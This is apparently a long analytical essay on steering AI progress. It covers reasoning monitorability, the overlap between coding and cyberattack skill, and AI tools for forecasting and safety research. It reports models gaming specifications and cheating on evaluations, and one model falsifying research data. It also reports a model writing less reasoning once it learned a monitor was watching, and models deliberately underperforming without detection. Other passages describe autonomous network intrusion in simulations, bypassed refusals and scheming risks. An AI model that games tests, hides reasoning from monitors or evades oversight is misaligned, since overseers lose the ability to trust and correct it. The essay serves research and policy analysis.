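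In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning contributes to the problem. They built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model works in sales and is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter, but it can meet the quota by recording an invalid sale. The researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning for reasoning.

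The second model cheated more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was about 43% in situations without coding and 301% in those with coding, perhaps because much of the reinforcement learning had used coding problems. Some of the difference may reflect ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

This finding supports part of Christiano's argument, since rewarding a model for its results does seem to bring the danger he hoped to avoid with readable steps. But companies adopted that training anyway because it worked. They didn't choose the safer design on its merits, which weakens another part of his argument.

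### How much the reasoning reveals

Researchers can still learn a lot by reading what these models write. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released before GPT-6 Astra, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that Sol could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 11 hours. The estimate rose above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number reliable.

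Even so, METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because it was fairly easy to see. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, since punishing a model for bad thoughts could teach it to stop writing them down. METR warned that it might worry more if later models seemed to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which models left out things that had affected their answers, made up a justification afterwards, or failed to mention that they were reward hacking. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) gives more encouraging results for harder tasks. Researchers gave models clues and checked whether an automated monitor could tell from the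 reasoning that a model had used one. When a model needed to reason in writing to use the clue, the reasoning almost always showed that it had used it.

The design of transformers helps to explain the difference. A transformer processes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, and information can only move from earlier layers to later ones. If an intermediate result needs more work than the remaining layers allow, the model has to write it out as text and start again from the first layer. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently long train of thought has to pass through the text. They call this the *necessity* to think out loud, as distinct from a *propensity* to do so when the model doesn't need to. A monitor that depends on propensity can catch some bad behaviour, but finding nothing suspicious doesn't show that the model is safe.

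Even necessity doesn't guarantee that people will understand the text. Korbak and colleagues identify several ways in which developers could lose this advantage:

- Much more reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary language.
- Rewarding reasoning that is short or looks harmless could make it a less accurate record.
- Training the final answers to please people could change the reasoning too, because the same network produces both.
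- New designs could let models reason at length without writing anything.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's bad behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter chains of thought, more of which were empty or almost empty. When Astra wrote longer ones, most of the gap with Sol closed. It didn't in a few kinds of test, because Astra gave an independent-sounding reason for an answer that the researchers had influenced by changing its instructions or surroundings.

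Astra also needs written reasoning less often. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it competition mathematics problems and made it answer without writing anything first. The institute estimates that Astra can solve about half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, a measure called the time horizon. Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's estimate may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. If the estimate is roughly right, far more tasks no longer require a model to show its reasoning.

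Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. In one test, OpenAI told models to follow a rule while reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window and then answered correctly.

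This control could help a model hide things. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read only the chain of thought detected less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of Sol's. In another experiment, Astra attacked a decoy system on OpenAI's instructions. When it learned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning, even though nobody had told it to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of these attacks.

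Some results were better. Astra couldn't secretly do mathematics that required long written reasoning while it worked on a coding task, so a plan that needs a lot of writing would probably still show up. Astra was also instructed to evade in most of the evasion tests, so those tests measure what it can do, which may be very different from what it normally does.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious bad behaviour as Sol. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning may receive fewer flags without behaving better, as METR warned.

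Tests that check what a model did are less vulnerable to this problem. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, a large improvement on Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. But in about half of the samples from Apollo's evaluations at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

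### Which advances to prefer

Companies can make a model better at reasoning by having it write more or by having it reason more internally. Korbak and colleagues want developers to consider readability when they choose between such options. They recommend that companies measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release. A company might reject a new design that reasons without text, or return to an earlier version of a model if the model's reasoning becomes less informative during training. About 40 researchers signed the proposal in July 2025, including Bengio and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

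OpenAI's Astra model soon tested how strong this preference was. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that part of the model uses *recurrent depth*, which passes information through the same group of layers several times without writing anything in between. Studies have found that models of this kind can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. Hiding some of the reasoning can also make it harder for competitors to copy a model by training on its output.

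Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who signed the 2025 proposal, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the new design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or punish the reasoning directly. It is still investigating the cause, but has found that control increased during reinforcement learning and correlated with the ability to answer without writing. OpenAI hasn't given outsiders enough detail about the design to check this.

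If OpenAI is right, refusing new designs won't be enough to keep reasoning readable. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed the 2025 proposal, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

Developers may be able to recover some of what they lose. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. Suppose a model has an 80% probability of giving a certain answer after the reasoning it wrote, but a 20% probability on average after the reasoning from all its attempts at the same question. The reward depends on the logarithm of 80/20, so this reasoning gets a positive score. Reasoning that gives no information about the answer scores zero. They also penalize the model for changing which answer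 it gives after the same reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

They tried this on a small model that had learned to cheat on coding problems and hide it. The model's cheating fell from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6%, and the share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. They also tried it on a larger model that they had trained to reason more briefly. On science questions, the method recovered about 56% of the lost monitorability and kept about 80% of the reduction in text. The results are promising, but the monitor still missed most of the small model's remaining cheating. The method also can't make a model need written reasoning for a problem it can solve without any.

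Building better agents and keeping their reasoning readable look very different under the four questions. Better agents have the larger near-term benefit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in forms, updates customer records and tests software. In simulated computer work, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Readable reasoning is less visibly useful to customers, but it can protect them. Korbak and colleagues quote a model that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that read this sentence could stop the payment.

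Readable agents probably carry less direct risk than equally capable agents that nobody can read, but they can still do serious harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down their reasoning, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that this was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. But the written reasoning didn't stop the attack, so companies need to read it while an agent is working and be able to interrupt the agent.

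Building better agents has high spillover into other AI progress. Prompting models to reason step by step gave companies a behavior they could train with reinforcement learning, although Christiano had expected progress on readable agents to be of little use for end-to-end systems. Work on measuring and preserving readability should have much less spillover. A rule against hidden reasoning might even slow other progress slightly by ruling out more efficient designs.

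Promoting readability also makes more difference than promoting better agents, because agents would improve anyway. Several people discovered step-by-step prompting independently, and companies now have strong reasons to improve their agents. They have weaker reasons to give up computing savings so that outsiders can understand a model. A company that does so gets a safer model even if its competitors refuse, so this approach needs less universal agreement than a general delay would. But if the savings are large, a company will find it hard to give them up alone.

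Funders and governments could therefore do more good by paying for independent tests of monitorability and a common standard than by paying for better agents. The standard would need to cover what a model can do without writing and whether people can understand what it does write. It would also need a minimum score. OpenAI says it won't accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't yet said what the limit is.

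## Coding skill and cyberattack skill

AI companies compete hard to improve their models' coding because customers soon notice whether an agent writes working software, though they may not care whether they can read its reasoning. In 2026, as a serious side effect of this work, models that had become very good at writing and repairing programs also became very good at breaking into computers.

### Why the two skills overlap

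Suppose a hospital's booking program checks that an appointment belongs to the patient who asks to see it, but skips the check if a receptionist has rescheduled the appointment. To find this mistake, a programmer or an attacker has to understand what the program should do, guess where it might do something else, and run it to find out. The programmer would then add the missing check, while the attacker would use the mistake to read other patients' appointments.

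After that the two jobs differ. The repair is often a small change, but turning a flaw into an *exploit*, a working attack, can be much harder because modern systems have several layers of protection. For a while this difference favoured defenders. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It had found flaws in the Firefox web browser, which Firefox's developers fixed in the next version. When asked to exploit those flaws in the old version, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

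The advantage didn't last. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two months after Opus 4.6, and the new model produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. It also made attacks possible for people who couldn't have carried them out themselves. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

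### Whether Anthropic trained for it

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do this. They say the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to give defenders early access to Mythos Preview, also attributes the model's cyber ability to its coding and reasoning skills.

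Outsiders can't easily check this, and "not explicitly" leaves room for cyber material that entered the training data incidentally. This happened at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which found cyber content and tasks about finding flaws in both its training text and its reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

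Moonshot then tried to separate the two skills. When training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed the cyber material, kept the general coding material, and compared the model with a similar unfiltered one. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0% and the unfiltered one 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

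This is fairly close to an experiment that can measure spillover, since the two models differed mainly in one respect. Most of the cyber ability survived, which supports Anthropic's account. But nobody has independently verified the scores, and the filter may have missed some material. Filtering worked better for O'Brien and colleagues, who removed hazardous biology from their models' training data. This would make sense if dangerous biology depends on specialist facts, while attackers and programmers find a missing check the same way.

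Trends in the two skills are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The similar pace doesn't prove that one skill causes the other, because more computing power would improve both.

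### The simulated attacks of 2026

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. Its simulation The Last Ones involves a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

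By May, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. In December, AISI published results from a harder simulation, Zero Energy.

| Simulation | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
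| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, luck could easily explain small differences in this table, such as the gap between 3 successes and 6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an earlier test in which GPT-5.5 succeeded twice instead of three times. The Zero Energy results are too one-sided for luck to explain.

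The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI gave Zero Energy much stronger protections and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the models found routes that its designers had not put there on purpose. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that one further GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost $168 or less. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected its tests to last much longer, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

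The test still favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

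A test by the security company Irregular suggests that the models still couldn't do many things. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems. That is a large improvement on Sol's 34, but Astra still failed more than 60% of the challenges.

OpenAI's cyber risk ratings for its models rose just as quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High risk for the first time, as a precaution. In September it placed GPT-6 Astra at the next level, Critical. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

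### Flaws found, flaws fixed and software released

Defenders have gained a great deal from the same abilities. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had existed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers have fixed both flaws.

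The search was also cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 and found several dozen other problems. Most of the model's reports also seem reliable. Security professionals hired by Anthropic checked 198 of them and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89%.

Repairs were much slower. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. This was partly because Anthropic had been searching for only a few weeks and had people check the most serious reports first, so that volunteer developers wouldn't receive more than they could handle. But with so few flaws fixed, the number found is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is.

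Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that much of the real harm comes from flaws that developers have already fixed, on machines whose users haven't installed the update. The published fix can even show attackers where the flaw was. If AI helps developers publish fixes faster than hospitals and small companies can install them, those organisations could be worse off for a time.

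Ordinary programming seems to have a similar bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it. The near-term benefit of better coding models is therefore large, but much smaller than one would expect from the amount of code.

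### Giving defenders a head start

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version of differential technological development in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it *d/acc*, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He thinks people tend to live more safely and freely where defending is easier than attacking, so he wants to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. He also prefers defences that work without a central authority deciding whom to trust.

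Coding models don't fit this idea very well. Cleaner indoor air doesn't help anyone spread a disease, but a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. AI companies have instead tried to give defenders an advantage by controlling who gets the strongest tools first.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and then to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. In October 2026 it launched an expanded programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for. This spreads the tools more widely, as Buterin would want, but Anthropic alone still decides who counts as a defender.

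OpenAI released Astra more widely and relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and, according to TRT Haber, requires further security checks before giving users broader access. The refusal rate is much better than before, but a failure rate of 8.5% is worrying if an attacker can keep trying, so OpenAI also has to detect and stop the attempts.

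These restrictions work only until somebody releases a similar model without them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor who uses it or take it back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber ability of leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. The models refused few requests, and AISI got past those refusals by asking again. The open models were also cheaper. One attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model got less far.

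Results from other tests vary more. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, while top American models averaged 76.2%. Open models had probably matched the closed models of early 2026 but not the jump in ability that began with Mythos Preview. AISI says its results don't predict how soon they will, but the NCSC expects open models to reach Astra's level of cyber ability during 2027.

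So defenders may have several months, which is enough time to fix the most important programs but probably not to replace a hospital's old computers.

Defenders get this lead from the restrictions, not from having the model sooner. If spillover from coding to cyberattack skill is close to 100%, building the model 60 days sooner also brings the danger forward by about 60 days. If restrictions then keep attackers from getting anything similar for 150 days, defenders have a 150-day lead, but they would have had the same lead if the company had built the model later and restricted it in the same way. Building the model sooner helps defenders only if a less careful developer was about to release a similar one to everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI may each believe this about their competitors, but the belief also suits their commercial interests.

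### Handling the danger where people use AI

Some critics think policymakers pay too much attention to the models themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They want governments to deal with catastrophic risks mainly by building resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent and recover from harm. They oppose drastic measures based on the fear that people will lose control of superintelligent AI.

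Part of their reasoning is that a model often lacks the information to determine how its work will be used. A persuasive email might be an advertisement or an attempt to steal a password, and the text alone may not show which. An email provider that can see who sent it, and to how many people, is better placed to block it. A request to find the hospital's missing check also looks much the same whether it comes from the hospital or a thief.

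Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that trying to stop dangerous models from spreading is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Resilience relies on many separate defences, so one failure matters less.

The cyber case supports much of this. Restrictions on closed models will help for only months if open models keep up, and filtering removed only a modest part of Kimi's cyber ability. China has proposed export controls on AI tools for finding flaws, which would also keep those tools from defenders abroad. The NCSC mostly advises organisations to become more resilient by disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, installing patches within hours, watching for intruders and practising recovery from an attack. Haigh says none of this is new and the tools already exist.

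The history of *fuzzers*, programs that test software with huge numbers of random inputs, is also somewhat encouraging. When they first became common, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but they are now an important part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers too, after a period that "may be tumultuous".

It is harder to agree that society is adapting fast enough. Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, sum up preparation for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". The NCSC was much less comfortable in November 2026, when its *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover long-standing weaknesses. TRT Haber reports that an AI-assisted attack on Britain's welfare department that month kept millions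 of people from using many of its online services for days. The government had not said who was responsible, and it is unclear how much AI contributed, but the disruption shows how hard recovery can be even for a large public body.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this problem. Their follow-up warns that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience may be forced into harsher measures. But resilience takes time to build, and the models went from finishing an undefended simulation to finishing a well-protected one in less than eight months. Restricting access therefore seems to complement resilience, because it gives organisations time to build it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, agrees that nobody should slow down defensive capabilities while adversaries improve their attacks.

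### What to favour when the skills can't be separated

Better coding has a very large near-term benefit for almost everyone who uses software. It also carries high direct risk, because criminals can misuse it and AI agents with these skills can break into systems without anyone's permission. On present evidence, nearly all improvement in coding carries over to cyberattack. It also speeds up other AI progress, since AI companies use coding models to write their own software. If any one company held back, coding skill would probably advance almost as fast, because so many others want the same customers. Few advances fit so poorly with the premise that somebody can favour the safe direction over the dangerous one.

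Steering is more likely to work after a model exists. A developer can decide who uses it first, and funders can pay for the slow work that follows a discovery, such as checking reports, writing repairs for programs that volunteers maintain, and installing those repairs in hospitals and local governments. This work is neglected, though it gives attackers almost no help apart from what a published repair reveals. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source groups and offered $100 million in use of its own model, although finding flaws was already much cheaper and faster than fixing them. A funder who wants defenders to gain more than attackers would do better to reverse that ratio than to pay for a model that finds even more flaws.

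## AI for forecasting, philosophy and safety research

AI models now find software flaws much faster than people can decide what to do about them. Some AI safety researchers want AI to help with those decisions too. They would like it to predict where technology is heading, compare policies, help rivals reach agreements and do research on making more advanced AI safe. They want to speed up the development of these abilities so that the abilities arrive before the dangers they are meant to deal with.

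### What people would build

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the broadest case for such tools. Some would help people understand their situation, some would help them cooperate, and others would target a particular danger.

Suppose two governments are considering a treaty that limits the size of the AI models either may train. Forecasting tools could estimate how soon each side would reach a dangerous capability without the treaty. If both governments trusted the tools because of their track record, they would at least start from the same expectations. A negotiating tool could then search a huge number of possible terms, using information that neither side would show the other. An AI inspector could check the other side's data centres and report only whether it was keeping to the limit.

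Forethought's list also includes AI that checks facts, screens orders for dangerous viruses, protects AI companies from theft and automates safety research. AI that is good at philosophy could help people think through moral questions, such as how to treat new kinds of minds, before making decisions they can't reverse.

Some of these tools could do harm. Forethought warns that better coordination could help a small group take power and keep it. A government could also use a tool for making binding promises to make binding threats, and people could use such tools to lock in a choice before they are wise enough to make it well.

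Training data is often scarce, so a funder who wants one of these tools sooner could pay researchers to save their working notes as well as their finished papers, or collect examples of bad decisions with explanations of what went wrong. The funder could also support benchmarks, since developers compete to do well on them. Some obstacles have little to do with AI, such as a confusing interface or officials who don't trust the product. As AI takes over more research, progress on each subject will also depend on how much computing power company leaders give it.

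Forethought expects only a few weeks or months of acceleration for tools that companies already want to sell, but many months or even years for neglected ones. Even a short gain could matter if it means a remedy arrives before the danger instead of after it. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists reasons the gain may not last. Companies may invest less in a tool once a charity funds it, and a new generation of AI may make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to older translation software.

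The group prefers speeding up good applications to slowing down bad ones, partly because anyone can start building a tool alone, while a delay may need everyone's agreement. Being able to act alone is an advantage when the tool is harmless, but it becomes a problem when people disagree about that, because the most optimistic group can go ahead even if every other group has good reasons to hold back.

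### Questions with late answers and questions with none

Forecasting is probably the easiest of these abilities to train, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

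It takes about 340 of a forecaster's 70% predictions to tell whether they come true 70% or 75% of the time, even if the questions are unrelated. Developers can collect that many predictions about next month's prices and elections, but not about questions like whether a treaty on AI would prevent a war. A system that beat the best human forecasters on short-term questions could therefore still give poor advice about the treaty.

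Past events offer a partial way round this. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Stastny suggest giving AI systems different habits of reasoning, showing them only what people knew at an earlier time, and checking which habits lead to good predictions. Developers would have to keep later events out of the training data, or the systems might answer from memory. It may also be hard to find past situations that resemble the one people are worried about.

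Philosophical questions, unlike forecasts, don't eventually get an answer that a model's reasoning can be checked against. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks of how well models reason about questions that experiments can't readily settle. The benchmarks include the sort of argument people use in philosophy and in thinking about the future of AI. The researchers, from Redwood Research and Anthropic, hope to measure abilities that AI would need to help people plan for AI risks.

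Measuring these abilities depends heavily on human judgement. A model that learns from philosophers' verdicts may learn which arguments philosophers like, much as a model trained with RLHF can learn to give answers that merely look good. Greenblatt and Stastny propose testing for this by training a model with weaker judges and having better judges assess its work. If its work gets much worse as the training judges get weaker, the model is probably learning the judges' mistakes. They also suggest asking a model to reproduce research that safety organisations never published, since the model couldn't have read the answers.

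### Automating safety work before the danger arrives

Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to have these abilities so that a company could *defer* to it, which means letting AI do virtually all the work of making its successors safe, choosing a strategy and handling outside threats, such as a reckless competitor. They expect AI to become too fast and capable for people to check most of its work, and they think a company may then have to defer. They say that deferring in a hurry would be hugely risky and that they would much rather have more time, but they think it may be the best option for a company that can't get more time.

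They aim to bring forward the point when AI can do all safety work, relative to even more dangerous milestones. They hope not to bring those milestones forward too, but admit that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable".

They give several reasons why the order matters. AI might become able to seize power before it can do every kind of safety research. An AI system that is good at safety research but otherwise fairly weak is less likely to be *scheming*, or hiding its own aims while pretending to cooperate. If AI has to become much more capable in general before it can handle philosophical questions, it may also become much better at reasoning in ways people can't see. And if AI can start this work earlier, it has more time to do it before the next danger arrives.

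A supporter of the plan roughly estimates how much AI would have to speed up safety research. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a reckless one and has to solve safety problems that would take people 25 to 125 years. To solve them before the reckless company catches up, it would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people. Running AI at 50 times human speed with a hundred times as many workers might achieve this, even if the extra workers speed things up only tenfold. But if people have to understand and check everything, the supporter expects a speed-up of perhaps ten times, far less than the company needs.

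The calculation explains why anyone would consider deferring, though the inputs are guesses. It also shows when better philosophical reasoning would help little. If the company never defers, human checking limits the pace and smarter AI mostly adds risk. If the company keeps training larger models until a fixed date, regardless of what they can already do, it won't use the improvement to stop at a weaker and safer model.

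Greenblatt and Stastny hope that AI with roughly the judgement of the best human experts would make its successors wiser and more trustworthy, and that they would do the same for theirs, so the first AI need not be perfect. They guess that, with a good start and about a month's lead, the AI would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. That figure depends heavily on the good start. For most of their analysis they assume that scheming has already been dealt with, although they think it would account for most of the remaining risk at a careful company.

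They expect companies to do part of the necessary work anyway, because customers want AI that can handle hard-to-check tasks. But companies have less reason to improve AI's judgement on questions with slow or unclear feedback, or to train it for safety research that doesn't make their products more useful.

### AI that advises people to stop

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, used to focus on making AI better at philosophy. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, he proposes the possibly easier goal of improving AI's strategic competence, its ability to judge large decisions and their consequences. A strategically competent AI might recognise that nobody yet knows how to let AI systems improve themselves safely. It could then advise people to pause and help them work out how to do it safely.

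Dai thinks strategy may be easier to teach than philosophy because the goal is clearer and it builds on simpler kinds of planning that developers can already train. He also prefers having AI give strategic advice to having it refuse to work on more capable AI. A company would see refusal as disobedience and could probably train it away, whereas advice leaves the decision to people.

He warns that the plan could backfire if the AI systems aren't aligned, because being better at strategy would make it easier for them to take over.

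One reader expected strategic competence to improve along with general ability anyway, in which case special work on it would change little. Another pointed out that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't get the world to cooperate. Good advice alone doesn't solve that problem, although it might help if several rival governments trusted it.

A company might also train its AI to give advice that is more convenient for the company. Redwood Research notes that an honest system with a good understanding of its situation might tell employees that their company is being reckless. The company would then have an incentive to train the system not to say so, or to avoid giving it such good judgement. Outside funders could partly avoid this problem by paying for AI advisers that don't belong to an AI company, though these would probably run on less capable models.

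### The objections

In 2026 one critic argued against speeding up AI abilities just because they seem useful for safety. The critic's main concern is that many of the same weaknesses hold back both safety research and ordinary AI research. Today's models judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual problems and become unreliable when no test can check their answers. An AI company would want to fix all of these, since its researchers also have to choose promising ideas and interpret confusing experiments.

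*Anti-Slop Interventions?* takes a similar but more hopeful view. It takes seriously the possibility that AI is most likely to cause disaster through "slop", meaning plausible but poor work, rather than through scheming. A company could believe that AI had solved a safety problem when the AI had only written a convincing paper. Capabilities researchers and safety researchers both want less slop. This makes it easier to find support for work on reducing it, but also means that success would speed up both kinds of research.

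The critic also argues that some safety work takes calendar time, such as campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new research idea or developing ways to verify how others use computing power. If dangerous AI arrives sooner, there is less time for all of this. Using AI to lobby for a pause wouldn't necessarily make up for the lost time, because the AI companies would have the best models and could use them to argue against one.

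An older argument applies the same reasoning to research. Suppose making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can divide up 900 of these, but the other 100 go to four problems that each need 25 consecutive years of work, however many people are hired. Supporters of deferring have a good reply, because AI thinking 50 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in six months. But it couldn't make a parliament negotiate and pass a law 50 times as fast.

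The critic also doubts that a lack of skill is what stops people from handing safety research to AI. Models can already be dishonest or flatter their users, and nobody knows how to prevent this reliably. If people can't trust an AI system's research, making the system cleverer doesn't solve the problem, and companies will probably make it cleverer anyway. The critic would rather work directly on trustworthiness, for example by studying how models behave when they realise they are being tested. Greenblatt and Stastny agree that trustworthiness is essential, but they think skill is also necessary and that companies may take too long to develop it.

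Finally, the critic finds a tension in how some people defend the work. They say that improving AI's conceptual reasoning is quite feasible because companies have neglected it. But when asked whether this might speed up AI in general, they say companies have spent billions and already made the easy improvements. If conceptual reasoning is an important part of AI research, these claims can't both be true.

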